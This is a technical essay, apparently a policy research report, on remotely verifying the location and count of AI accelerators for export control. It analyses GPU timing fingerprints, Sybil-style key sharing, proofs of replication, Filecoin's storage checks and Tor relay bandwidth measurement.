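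Adding a nonce to the hash would prove only that somebody assembled the certificate recently. The nonce could instead choose which parts of the cache the chip reads, but the host could record the whole map first. Alpay and Başaran's map of an L40, with 142 multiprocessors and 256 places, would take up about 145 kilobytes. The host would not even need all of it. They found that a simple formula,

$$L = \mu + a(\text{multiprocessor}) + b(\text{place}),$$

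explains 87% of the variation in delay, where $\mu$ is the overall average and $a$ and $b$ are corrections for each multiprocessor and each place. One more term raises this to 98%. A few hundred numbers are therefore enough for a decoy to invent a convincing map, with a little random variation added.

### Threads racing for a counter

Tee and Happel designed a GPU fingerprint that changes with the verifier's challenge. Earlier work had fingerprinted GPUs remotely, including DrawnApart, which Laor, Mehanna and colleagues published in 2022. In 2025 Hohentanner and colleagues showed that GPUs differ in the order in which their threads reach a shared counter, and Tee and Happel built on that approach.

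Their scheme has a registration phase before sale and a verification phase afterwards:

1. Someone runs the fingerprinting program on every new chip with many random seeds and stores the results.
2. Later, a trusted server sends the chip one of those seeds, which it has not used before.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the fingerprint.
4. The server compares it with the stored result and checks the response time.

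In each round of the program, the seed selects one thread in every multiprocessor and gives it a random delay. The thread waits, adds one to a counter that all the multiprocessors share, and records the value it found there. A thread that arrives early records a low number and one that arrives late a high number. The program warms the chip up first, runs many rounds, brings all the multiprocessors back into step at intervals, and joins the recorded numbers into one long list. The distance between two fingerprints $F$ and $G$ is the sum of the differences between their entries,

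$$d(F,G) = \sum_j |F_j - G_j|.$$

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s on vast.ai, a computing marketplace, and ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks, and repeated this for the possible splits. A check counted as correct if the closest registered fingerprint came from the same chip. Single checks were correct 98.8% of the time, and using the better match from two checks raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

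This is the most direct evidence that software can tell apart accelerators of the same model, and it needed no machine learning. But the verifier has a harder task than choosing the closest of 24 chips. It must decide whether an answer comes from one particular chip or from a chip that may not be in the registry, so it needs a cut-off distance. Tee and Happel report no error rates for a cut-off, and note that runs on the same chip occasionally differ a lot. An error rate of 1.2% would produce 120 false alarms a day among 10,000 chips. Even the paired result is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5%.

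Some of the separation might also come from the chips' surroundings. Rented GPUs probably sit in several servers with different cooling and host software, and either could affect the timing. Moving the same chips between servers and repeating the test would show whether the surroundings contribute.

### Enrolment and ageing

The verifier can check only seeds that it registered, which limits how many questions it can ask. A daily check for five years needs 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registration would occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours. That may be practical for operators, who already run hours of acceptance tests on new servers, but it would add a lot of time to a factory test.

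The list of seeds must also stay secret. If it leaked, an operator could run all 1,825 seeds in about an hour and a half, save the answers and ship the chip away. Without the list he would have to guess, and a chip can run only about 11 million seeds a year, too few to cover every possible value of a long random seed.

Chips already in data centres have no registered fingerprints. The scheme requires somebody to measure each chip while its identity is certain, so an inspector would have to visit, or the chips would have to go back to the manufacturer.

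Tee and Happel leave open whether a fingerprint survives transport, power cycling, temperature changes and years of use. They suggest modelling the changes or registering each chip under several conditions, which would multiply the registration time. They also expect a larger population to require more fingerprints per chip.

The L40 measurements suggest that operating conditions matter. After an hour at full load, the average delay for each multiprocessor had drifted by less than 0.1 cycles. But a classifier that Alpay and Başaran had trained on an idle card to recognise individual multiprocessors was right only 8.5% of the time on the busy card. Training it on measurements taken under load raised its accuracy to 91.4%. The coarse timing pattern persisted but its fine details shifted, so a verifier who registered idle chips could fail to recognise them under load. Six hours is also very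 short compared with a chip's working life.

### Could an impostor predict the answers?

Tee and Happel's program may not meet their own condition that nobody can compute the right fingerprint in time without the chip.

Suppose that, for a given seed, the thread in multiprocessor $i$ waits for a time $\delta_i$, and its request then takes a time $\ell_i$ to reach the counter. It arrives at

$$t_i = \delta_i + \ell_i + \text{noise},$$

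and the value it records depends on its place in the order of arrival. Anyone who knows the seed can calculate the $\delta_i$, because they come from the program. The part that distinguishes one chip from another would then be the travel times $\ell_i$, only 132 numbers for an H200. An operator could estimate these numbers while he still has the chip, then calculate the arrival order for any new seed by sorting. A cheap processor could sort 132 numbers many thousands of times in 2.9 seconds.

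The real program may be harder to predict than this. Requests that arrive together can delay one another, and the regular resynchronisation may bring out effects that no simple formula captures. Tee and Happel say that they improved the program by trial and error rather than from a detailed understanding of the chip, so they don't know which effects it measures. But a few hundred numbers reproduce the L40 map almost completely, which suggests that delays on these chips are fairly regular. The verifier also has to tolerate the normal variation between runs on the genuine chip, so an impostor would pass if its prediction errors were no larger than that variation.

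In one week with the chip, the operator could run about 200,000 seeds, which is plenty of data for building a model of it. If he instead stole the verifier's registry, he could look up the answer to every registered seed. The verifier could avoid storing answers by building its own model of each chip, which would also let it use unregistered seeds. But if the verifier can build an accurate model, the operator probably can too, and his model would pass unless it missed the deadline. Designers of purpose-built unclonable circuits face the same difficulty, but they can choose circuits that are slow to simulate.

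Testing this would not be difficult. Someone could collect fingerprints from one H200 for several thousand seeds, fit a model to most of them, and measure how accurately the model predicts the rest. Until someone does this test, it seems safer to assume that a prepared operator could predict the answers.

Tee and Happel propose several fingerprinting programs, with more held in reserve, so that an operator who has broken the known ones could still fail a new one. This would help, but a program can identify a chip only if somebody ran it on that chip at registration. The verifier would have to run all the reserve programs on each chip before sale and keep them secret, and each program stops being secret the first time an operator receives it.

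Besides prediction, an operator could get around the test by relaying the seed to the diverted chip itself, as with any long challenge. The response would then come from the right chip in the wrong location.

Both problems disappear when the verifier controls the machine. If an owner has to send a chip to an embassy, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, staff could put it in their own server and run the fingerprinting program. The owner could not relay the seed or substitute a model's answer, and a different H200 with a copied serial number would have to match the registered fingerprint by chance. Even the fixed latency map would be useful there, if chips of the same model differ enough and each chip's map changes little over the years.

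## One accelerator answering for many keys

Suppose an owner declares 1,000 H100s at a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, sends 900 of them to Shenzhen, and keeps the other 100 along with all 1,000 keys. Whenever a challenge arrives for a missing chip, one of the remaining H100s answers it. Because an H100 in Kuala Lumpur does the work, neither a time limit nor a distance limit reveals that the other chips are gone. The verifier can still control when the challenges arrive.

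### Why the tests have to overlap

When one accelerator answers for many keys, it is a Sybil attack, the term io.net's chief executive used for the fake GPUs on his network. Douceur analysed the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do work for one another and one computer can join under many names. Unless someone trustworthy vouches for them, two machines can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing a task that one machine could not do alone.

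Douceur showed that such tests have two limits. A machine with ten times the resources of the weakest machine that has to pass can pose as ten machines. If the tests come at different times, one machine can pose as any number, because it can reuse the same resources for each test. He called the second limit insurmountable for computing speed and bandwidth. An H100 that needs 71 milliseconds for the large matrix multiplication could answer for more than a million keys a day if the challenges arrived one after another.

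Testing each key at an independent random time rarely catches a shared accelerator. If one accelerator serves ten keys and each key gets a ten-second test at a random moment every day, two tests overlap only about once every three months. The verifier then sees one late answer, which looks like an ordinary false alarm, and the key passes the retest.

Douceur's remedy is a trusted authority that vouches for one identity per machine, and one of his examples is a platform that ties machines to keys in their hardware. NVIDIA's certificates do this for accelerators as long as each key stays with its accelerator. Once a smuggler has separated them, the verifier has to test resources instead. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which categorises 90 papers, found that resource tests were the most commonly proposed solution despite Douceur's result.

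### How many keys one accelerator can serve

Let $f$ be the share of an accelerator that one challenge takes up. The accelerator can then answer for

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{f} \right\rfloor$$

keys at the same moment, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a memory test, $f$ is the size of the challenge data divided by the size of the memory. For a multiplication, it is the computing time divided by the time available before the deadline, because the accelerator can do several multiplications in a row and still be on time.

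| Challenge | Hardware that answers | Share used | Keys per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB memory test | H100, 80 GB | 25% | 4 |
| 60 GB memory test | H100, 80 GB | 75% | 1 |
| 60 GB memory test | H200, 141 GB | 43% | 2 |
| 71 ms multiplication, 150 ms limit | H100 | 47% | 2 |
| The same, taking 31 ms | B200 | 21% | 4 |
| Short round of 3.8 ms, with 9 ms left after network delay | H100 | 42% | 2 |

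The multiplication rows show that a loose time limit is a much bigger problem here than when testing a single chip. The verifier set the limit at 150 milliseconds so that unusually slow H100s would pass, but that limit also lets an owner divert half of a fleet of ordinary H100s. Recording a separate limit for each chip at an inspection would remove most of this slack.

Accelerators could also pool the memory that a test leaves free. A 60-gigabyte test leaves 20 gigabytes free on each H100, so three H100s could together hold the data for a fourth key, unless the test is designed so that splitting the data slows it down. With a 75-gigabyte test, covering one extra key would take the spare memory of 15 H100s.

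Testing a sample of the keys doesn't avoid the problem, because the owner with 100 real H100s can answer for any 100 keys the verifier tests at the same time. If $m$ keys pass together, the verifier learns only that the site has access to about $f \times m$ accelerators. To show that 90% of a declared fleet exists, the verifier has to test at least 90% of the keys in the same window.

### Data that two keys cannot share

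The rule assumes that every key's challenge needs its own work. If the verifier sent the same nonce to 1,000 keys, one accelerator could compute the product once and the decoys could sign it with all 1,000 keys, so each key needs a different nonce. Some puzzles allow work to be shared even with different nonces. Douceur describes a hash puzzle in which a machine can put several challenges into one string and solve them all with one search, although the verifier can detect this by comparing the solutions.

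Memory tests need the same care, because a cloud company that serves one language model from 1,000 accelerators has the same weights in all of them and can answer a question about the weights from any copy. People who pay strangers to store files face the same problem, because a provider that promises three copies can keep one and use it to answer checks on all three.

Benet, Dalrymple and Greco (2017), in *Proof of Replication*, proposed a test for whether separate copies of data are being stored. It has to stop three kinds of cheating: storing one copy under several identities, fetching the data from another provider when the question arrives, and regenerating the data on demand. They encode each copy with its own key, so that no two copies are alike, and make the encoding slow. They suggest that encoding should take 10 or 100 times as long as an honest answer.

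Fisch, Bonneau and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Proof-of-Replication for Filecoin Mining*, describe a basic version. The prover splits the file into blocks $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and stores

$$R_i = \mathrm{Enc}\big(d_i \oplus H(id \,\|\, i)\big),$$

where $id$ is the identifier of the copy, $H$ is a hash function, and $\mathrm{Enc}$ is slow to compute but quick to undo. The verifier asks for a few random blocks, decodes them and compares them with the original file. Someone who answers under $k$ identities needs the combined space of all $k$ copies. For accelerators, the identifier would be the device's public key.

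The basic version is weak against parallel hardware. It encodes each block separately, so a cheater with enough processors can rebuild all the blocks in the time it takes to rebuild one, and only needs the few that the verifier requests. An accelerator has thousands of parallel units, so testing its memory would require the later versions, which make each block depend on many earlier blocks, as in a proof of space.

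The proof also has to be tight. If a cheat could pass a 60-gigabyte test with 40 gigabytes, one H100 could answer for two keys. *Tight Proofs of Space and Replication* (Fisch, 2018) gives a construction that lets the designer bring the least space a cheat needs as close to the full amount as they want.

Fisch and colleagues point out that all the copies could still be on one hard drive. Similarly, one server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory could hold the data for 25 accelerator keys at 60 gigabytes each. Only a deadline shows where the data is. The two-processor server described earlier would need about 1.2 seconds to read the data for all 25 keys, while 25 H100s would need 18 milliseconds.

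### How Filecoin tests at different times

Filecoin, a network that pays people in cryptocurrency to store files, checks its providers at staggered times. According to Filecoin's *Proof-of-Spacetime (PoSt)*, the network divides each provider's day into 48 half-hour deadlines and assigns every stored unit to one of them. Each provider's day starts at a random time. A provider who misses a deadline loses part of a deposit.

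Douceur had allowed for this exception. Storage lasts, so a verifier can keep asking about the same data, and a provider who deletes one copy to make room for another will eventually fail a check. According to Protocol Labs' *Filecoin Proof of Useful Space* (2023), the daily checks, like proofs of spacetime, deter cheating because rebuilding deleted data costs more than storing it. Filecoin's *Sealing pipeline* gives roughly three hours as the time to encode a 32-gibibyte unit, depending on the hardware, so repeating the encoding every day would not be worthwhile.

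Cost is a weaker deterrent when a cheater is hiding a diverted accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars, so a memory test for accelerators should rely on a short deadline instead. Suppose the verifier requires every H100 to keep 60 gigabytes of data, different for each key, in its high-bandwidth memory, and queries that data at random times. An owner could keep other keys' data on cheap drives or in the host computer, but loading one key's data over PCIe takes nearly a second. If the deadline is shorter than that, each H100 can serve only one key, and the verifier doesn't have to test different keys at the same time.

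As with the residency test on the H100, the operator loses the use of that memory. Douceur saw this as a major practical problem and suggested storing valuable data instead of random data. Filecoin does so by adding the file to a pseudo-random sequence that is slow to compute. But recovering the file means computing the sequence again, which is too slow for an accelerator that has to read its model's weights at terabytes a second. Most operators would surely prefer an occasional test that loads the data, runs for a few seconds and clears the memory. One accelerator could pass that kind of test for one key after another, so the test has to challenge all the keys at once.

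### Counting hard drives with a clock

Researchers have previously used simultaneous demands to count devices. In *How to Tell if Your Cloud Files Are Vulnerable to Drive Crashes*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2011) propose a test that customers of a storage company could use to check that their files are spread over several drives. They compare it to ordering two dozen pizzas from a shop that claims to have two ovens. If one oven needs two hours for the order and the pizzas arrive much sooner, the shop has a second oven.

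The customer and the company first agree which blocks of the file go on which drive. The test then works as follows:

1. The customer asks for one random block from each drive and starts a clock.
2. The server reads the blocks, and a hash of their contents determines which blocks it must read next.
3. After a set number of steps, the server returns a single hash of everything it read.

An honest server with three drives reads one block from each at every step. A server with two drives has to read twice from one of them. The second step keeps the server from seeing the whole list at the start and reading the blocks in a more efficient order.

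With a 1-gigabyte file and 175 steps, the honest server took about a second and the cheating server almost 400 milliseconds longer. That gap exceeded the 300 milliseconds Bowers and colleagues allowed for variation in network delay, so a distant customer could tell the two apart. With a 10-megabyte file the test failed, because the drives could answer from their built-in caches. They also tried a simple version on Mozy, a commercial backup service, which returned 500 random blocks in 2.449 seconds. A fast drive in their laboratory took 3.451 seconds, which they considered evidence that Mozy had spread the file over at least two drives.

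Bowers and colleagues designed their storage test for a company that cuts corners to save money, and they argue that no efficient test can stop a malicious one. A malicious company could encrypt the file and put the only copy of the encryption key on an extra drive, so that losing that drive would destroy the file. This trick would not fool an export-control agency, which only wants to count devices. Faster hardware is a bigger concern. Bowers and colleagues assumed that nobody would use flash storage to cheat, because flash then cost more than $2 a gigabyte and hard drives about 7 cents. A smuggler has more to gain and could keep a few B200s to answer challenges for many H100s.

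The number of steps needed also rises with the number of drives, because one missing drive matters less among many. A missing device is even harder to detect with multiplications than with disk reads, because the other accelerators can share its work, as in a large training job. If 10 out of 1,000 accelerators are missing, the site finishes only about 1% later. Simultaneous multiplications can therefore expose an owner who has diverted most of his accelerators, but not one who has diverted a few.

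### One window for every site

An accelerator can also answer for keys at another site, so a window has to include every site the accelerator could reach in time. With the 150-millisecond limit, an H100 can help a decoy up to 7,900 kilometres away. Two sites 15,800 kilometres apart could share an H100 halfway between them, so the window has to cover most of the world. With short rounds and a 12-millisecond limit, a helper has to be within 1,800 kilometres of the decoy, and sites more than 3,600 kilometres apart can have separate windows.

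Challenges sent from one place reach distant sites at different times, and a gap of 100 milliseconds is long enough for an H100 to finish one multiplication and start another. The gap becomes unimportant if the test is a series of short rounds lasting ten seconds in total, because the tests at all sites then overlap almost entirely. The verifier can prepare the answers on reference chips beforehand.

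The window should open without warning, like any other test. Even then, it occupies only the accelerators it covers, so a gaming card or an undeclared H100 within range could still be used to help.

Separate inspectors also have to coordinate the timing of their tests. Douceur showed that if members of a network test newcomers at different times and then vouch for them to one another, one machine can collect several identities. If an American agency and a treaty organisation tested at different times and added up their counts, an owner could use the same accelerators for both tests and have them counted twice.

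### Chips that are switched off

Some accelerators will always be off or under repair when the window opens. According to Filecoin's *Storage Miner*, a storage provider must declare a fault before the challenge window opens, and the network then leaves the faulty unit out of later proofs until it recovers. Accelerator operators would similarly keep a standing list of absent chips. They could not add to it once a test had begun, because they could then explain any failure as a repair.

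A smuggler could use the list of broken accelerators to hide missing ones. An owner with 1,000 keys and 900 accelerators could list a different 100 as broken each day, and every key would pass nine days out of ten. A verifier looking at one key at a time would see nothing odd. To catch this, it would have to notice that no more than 900 keys ever pass on the same day.

It is unclear how many absences should make a verifier suspicious. The 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite suggests that very few should, but Microsoft found defects in over 10% of Azure's servers, which suggests a much higher threshold. A verifier could ask owners to send in some of the chips they list as broken. Owners would lose little by doing so, because those chips aren't working anyway.

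### The price of ten seconds a day

A daily ten-second test takes about 0.012% of an accelerator's day. For 10,000 accelerators, that is about 28 accelerator-hours a day, or $83 if an accelerator-hour is worth $3.

In a large training job, when the tests happen matters more than how long they take in total. Thousands of accelerators work in step, and when one stops, the rest wait. If the verifier tested the chips in a 10,000-accelerator job one at a time, the ten-second pauses would stop the whole job for almost 28 hours in total. Testing them all at once would stop it for only ten seconds, and is also harder to cheat.

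The operator also has to clear the job from the accelerator's memory for the test. Moving 80 gigabytes from an H100 to the host computer and back takes about 2.5 seconds over PCIe, if the training software can pause that way. If it has to save its progress, shut down and restart, the interruption could last minutes. Ten minutes would waste about 1,700 accelerator-hours across the 10,000 chips, or about $5,000 a day at the same price. Operators would therefore have good reason to build a quick pause into their software. A verifier could also reduce the data they have to save by letting a job finish its current training step before starting the clock.

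## Tor relays and the measurement of claimed bandwidth

Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit, has faced a similar problem for almost 20 years. Volunteers run its machines and state how much traffic each one can carry, and a spy among them gains by exaggerating.

### What a false claim gains

A Tor relay is a server that passes on encrypted traffic for other people. The user's software, called the client, picks three relays and wraps each message in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one. Whoever runs the entry relay can see who the user is, and whoever runs the exit relay can see which site she is visiting. Someone who runs both can match the traffic at the two relays by its timing and link her to the site.

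At first, clients chose among relays with equal odds. As relays of very different speeds joined, Tor's developers changed the software to favour the fast ones. If relay $i$ advertises bandwidth $b_i$, a client picks it with a probability of about

$$\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

If a relay with a small share of the network advertises ten times its real bandwidth, it attracts almost ten times as many users as it should.

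Bauer, McCoy and colleagues (2007), in *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Tor*, measured what a relay could gain by overstating its bandwidth at a time when nobody checked the advertised figures. The Tor Project asked them not to experiment on the real network, so they built private ones on PlanetLab, a worldwide research testbed. They gave the 40 or 60 honest relays a range of speeds that matched a survey of the real network. They added a few dishonest relays, each of which could carry 20 kilobytes a second but advertised 1.5 megabytes a second.

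| Honest relays | False relays | Their real share of bandwidth | Their advertised share | Paths with false relays at both ends | Expected if clients chose evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.38% | 22% | 8.9% | 0.12% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.76% | 36% | 33.6% | 0.63% |
| 60 | 3 | 0.38% | 22% | 11.1% | 0.15% |
| 60 | 6 | 0.76% | 36% | 46.4% | 0.70% |

The exaggeration does not explain all of this. An advertised share of 36% should put false relays at both ends of only about 13% of paths. But the false relays also broke any path that they only partly controlled, which made the client try again. The paths that survived had either false relays at both ends or none at all, and the expected share of compromised paths rises to

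$$\frac{0.36^2}{0.36^2 + 0.64^3} \approx 33\%.$$

The same formula gives 9% for an advertised share of 22%, so it fits three of the four experiments well. Congestion on the honest relays, which Bauer and colleagues expected to strengthen the attack, might explain the poorer fit in the fourth.

Bauer and colleagues considered having Tor's central servers measure every relay. They warned that this would miss a relay that behaved well only towards the measurer.

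### TorFlow and sbws

*MirageFlow* (Sendner, Stang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tor began measuring relay bandwidth centrally in 2011 with a program called TorFlow, gradually moved to the Simple Bandwidth Scanner (sbws) from 2018, and had completely replaced TorFlow by early 2024. About six trusted servers, called bandwidth authorities, run the measurements.

TorFlow sorted the relays into groups of similar speed and downloaded files through pairs of them. It then gave each relay a weight, which clients used in place of the advertised bandwidth:

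$$w_i = a_i \times \frac{m_i}{\bar{m}},$$

where $m_i$ is the relay's measured speed, $\bar{m}$ is the average for all relays, and $a_i$ is still the relay's own claim. A relay that doubled its claim therefore doubled its weight. A relay could also recognise the test, because the authorities' addresses are public and their test paths have two relays instead of three. It could then serve the test at full speed and drop everyone else's traffic.

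*PeerFlow* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) tested both tricks in a simulated network of 498 relays. The cheating relay's traffic fell from 22.5 to 0.2 mebibytes a second, while its weight rose from 7% to 11% of the network's total. Its weight per unit of traffic was therefore 177 times as high as before. At that rate, an adversary with 1% of the bandwidth would attract 64% of connections. The factor comes from one simulated relay and mostly reflects how little traffic it carried, so it is a better guide to the scale of the problem than to the outcome of any particular attack.

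With sbws, an authority downloads parts of a one-gigabyte file through the relay under test and a second relay at least twice as fast, so that the second one doesn't limit the speed. It adjusts the amount until a download takes five to ten seconds, then makes five downloads of that size. The final weight still depends partly on the relay's own claim, and the test paths are as easy to recognise as before.

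Sendner and colleagues found that sbws also overstates the capacity of relays that share a machine. Operators can have a legitimate reason for sharing, since the Tor software does most of its work in a single thread and an operator needs several relays to make full use of a modern processor. But if the authorities test those relays at different times, each can be credited with the whole machine's capacity, just as one accelerator can answer challenges for many keys in turn.

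Sendner and colleagues confirmed the effect with five relays in a small private network, then used three months of Tor's records to estimate it for larger groups. Ten relays on one machine would together appear to have 9.9 times its capacity, and 120 relays 92.5 times. Overlapping tests would expose the sharing, but each authority runs only four or five tests at a time and has about 7,000 relays to cover. Even in the group of 120, 59% of the tests overlapped with no other. These figures are rough, because the records show only when each test ended and the researchers had to estimate when it began. By their estimate, ten servers with a little over 1% of the network's capacity could draw half its traffic.

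### Relays that measure one another

The relays already exchange traffic all day, so they could measure one another without any recognisable test. In EigenSpeed, a system that Snader and Borisov, in *EigenSpeed*, designed for peer-to-peer networks in general, each relay records the speed of its connections with the others and reports the results to the authorities. Let $T_{ij}$ be the speed that relay $i$ reports for relay $j$, scaled so that each relay's reports add up to one. The authorities look for weights $v$ that satisfy

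$$v_j = \sum_i v_i T_{ij},$$

so a relay's weight is an average of what the others report about it, and the reports of heavier relays count for more. The calculation starts from a few relays that the authorities trust.

Johnson and colleagues found several ways to cheat EigenSpeed. False relays can serve the trusted relays well, ignore the rest and report very high speeds for one another. In the researchers' calculations, this inflated the false relays' weight by 7.4 to 28.1 times, depending on how many relays the authorities trusted. Attackers could also abuse EigenSpeed's defence, which removes relays with unusual measurements. In one case, an adversary with under 2% of the bandwidth could get a fifth of the honest relays removed.

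Their alternative, PeerFlow, has the larger relays count the bytes they exchange with every other relay. The authorities discard the highest and lowest 25.6% of the reports, weighted by the reporting relays' capacity, and estimate each relay's traffic from the rest. Three allowances in this method limit how much a small adversary can gain:

- An honest relay that passes on a gigabyte exchanges it once on the user's side and once on the website's side, so the authorities credit it with the larger of the two totals. A cheat that exchanges two gigabytes on one side and passes nothing on gets credit for two, a factor of 2.
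- A cheat can ignore the small relays that don't count traffic, which hold 25% of the capacity, and those whose low reports the authorities will discard. This gives a factor of $1/(0.75 \times 0.744) \approx 1.79$.
- The authorities let a relay's weight exceed its proven capacity by 25%, so that a growing relay has a chance to show it can carry more.

Together these limit inflation to about 4.5 times. Johnson and colleagues also simulated an adversary who used each gain to influence the next round of measurements. Inflation stayed below 4.6 times if the adversary began with at most 4% of the network. A larger adversary could inflate its weight without limit unless the authorities had trusted relays to check against. If trusted relays hold a share $\tau$ of the capacity, the limit is $2/\tau$, or 10 times for a share of 20%.

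PeerFlow takes 14 days or more to measure the network. It also starts new relays with a simple download test that it does not treat as secure. According to Sendner and colleagues, later researchers used this starting phase to inflate bandwidth by a factor of 9, about double the stated limit.

### FlashFlow

In *FlashFlow*, Traudt, Jansen and Johnson (2020) showed that TorFlow also misjudged honest relays. In August 2019 they flooded 4,867 relays on the live network with traffic for 20 seconds each. The relays' combined estimate of their own capacity then rose by about 200 gigabits a second, or 50%. Many relays had apparently never been busy enough to reach their full speed.

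Their own system, FlashFlow, therefore makes no attempt to disguise the test as ordinary traffic and instead loads each relay fully:

1. Each authority picks a secret random time every day to test each relay.
2. At that time, a team of dedicated machines sends the relay random data as fast as it can for 30 seconds. The relay decrypts the data and sends them back.
3. The team keeps a record of one in every 100,000 packets and checks that those came back correctly.
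4. The relay holds its ordinary users to at most a quarter of its traffic during the test and reports how much it carried for them.
5. The authority adds the two amounts for each second and takes the median. Tor then uses the median of the authorities' results.

The small sample in the third step is enough to catch a relay that fakes many of its packets. A relay with a gigabit connection returns about 7 million packets in 30 seconds. If it faked a tenth of them to save time, the chance of the sample including none of the fakes would be below 0.1%.

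The fourth step leaves room for one lie. A relay with capacity $C$ could drop its users, spend all of $C$ on the test and still report a full quarter of user traffic. Its measured capacity would be

$$\frac{C}{1 - 0.25} \approx 1.33\,C.$$

In tests over the internet, FlashFlow measured relays to within 11% of their true capacity 95% of the time. In a simulation, three machines with a gigabit connection each could measure the whole Tor network in about five hours.

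The 1.33 limit applies only to a relay that has a machine to itself. Ten relays on one machine could together claim up to 13 times its capacity if their tests never overlapped. Traudt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing suspected relays simultaneously. Sendner and colleagues add that a relay knows which authority wants to test it and could refuse some connections, which would help an operator keep the tests from overlapping. FlashFlow does not check whether a relay serves anyone between tests, and a 30-second test may measure a speed that the relay can't sustain.

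The published factors rest on different kinds of evidence, so they give only a rough ranking:

| System | Who measures | Published worst-case inflation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorFlow | Bandwidth authorities | 177 times | Simulation of one cheating relay |
| sbws | Bandwidth authorities | 92.5 times | Model of 120 relays on one machine |
| EigenSpeed | The relays themselves | 28.1 times | Calculation with 5% of relays trusted |
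| PeerFlow | The relays themselves | 4.6 times, or 10 with 20% trusted | Analysis by its designers, for a small adversary and for one of any size |
| FlashFlow | Teams of dedicated machines | 1.33 times | Analysis by its designers, for one relay per machine |

### What carries over to accelerators

Tor's authorities don't mind which machine carries traffic as long as it flows through a known address. If a volunteer replaces an old server with a faster one and keeps the same key, everyone benefits. A regulator with a chip registry is looking for one particular chip, so replacing the chip and keeping its key could be fraud. A Tor relay's operator cheats by making the relay behave differently during a test than it does the rest of the day, but an accelerator's owner does nothing wrong by stopping all other work to answer a challenge.

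Tor's tests also resist distant helpers, because all the test data must enter and leave through the relay's own connection, and forwarding them elsewhere uses up the bandwidth being tested. Forwarding a matrix challenge, by contrast, uses almost no bandwidth. Traudt and colleagues designed FlashFlow to be accurate regardless of network delay, whereas a verifier checking an accelerator's location relies on that delay. Tor's experience is therefore little help against relayed accelerator challenges.

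Testing at full load also applies to AI accelerators. FlashFlow leaves up to a quarter of a relay's measured traffic unchecked, so three machines can pass as four. A loose time limit would similarly let an accelerator's owner pass with less hardware than claimed.

Verifiers can also test accelerators all at once, and far more easily than Tor relays. Traudt and colleagues' measurement teams need about 2.84 times the capacity of the relay they are testing. They estimate the whole network's capacity at 608 gigabits a second, so testing every relay at once would take about 1,700 gigabits a second of measuring capacity. A verifier only has to send each accelerator a nonce, so it can challenge thousands at once over an ordinary connection.

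Bandwidth tests have proved difficult to hide in Tor. Sendner and colleagues sent test downloads through three relays, like ordinary traffic, and trained a classifier to recognise them from five packets. Its precision and recall were above 99%. A challenge to multiply random matrices would be at least as conspicuous, but an accelerator verifier only needs to keep the time of the challenge secret. FlashFlow's secret schedule is therefore a better model than attempts to disguise the test.

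Peer measurement is the Tor bandwidth-measurement method least useful for checking accelerators. EigenSpeed and PeerFlow rely on honest, independently run relays to outweigh dishonest ones, but the accelerators in a data centre usually exchange data only with others under the same operator's control.
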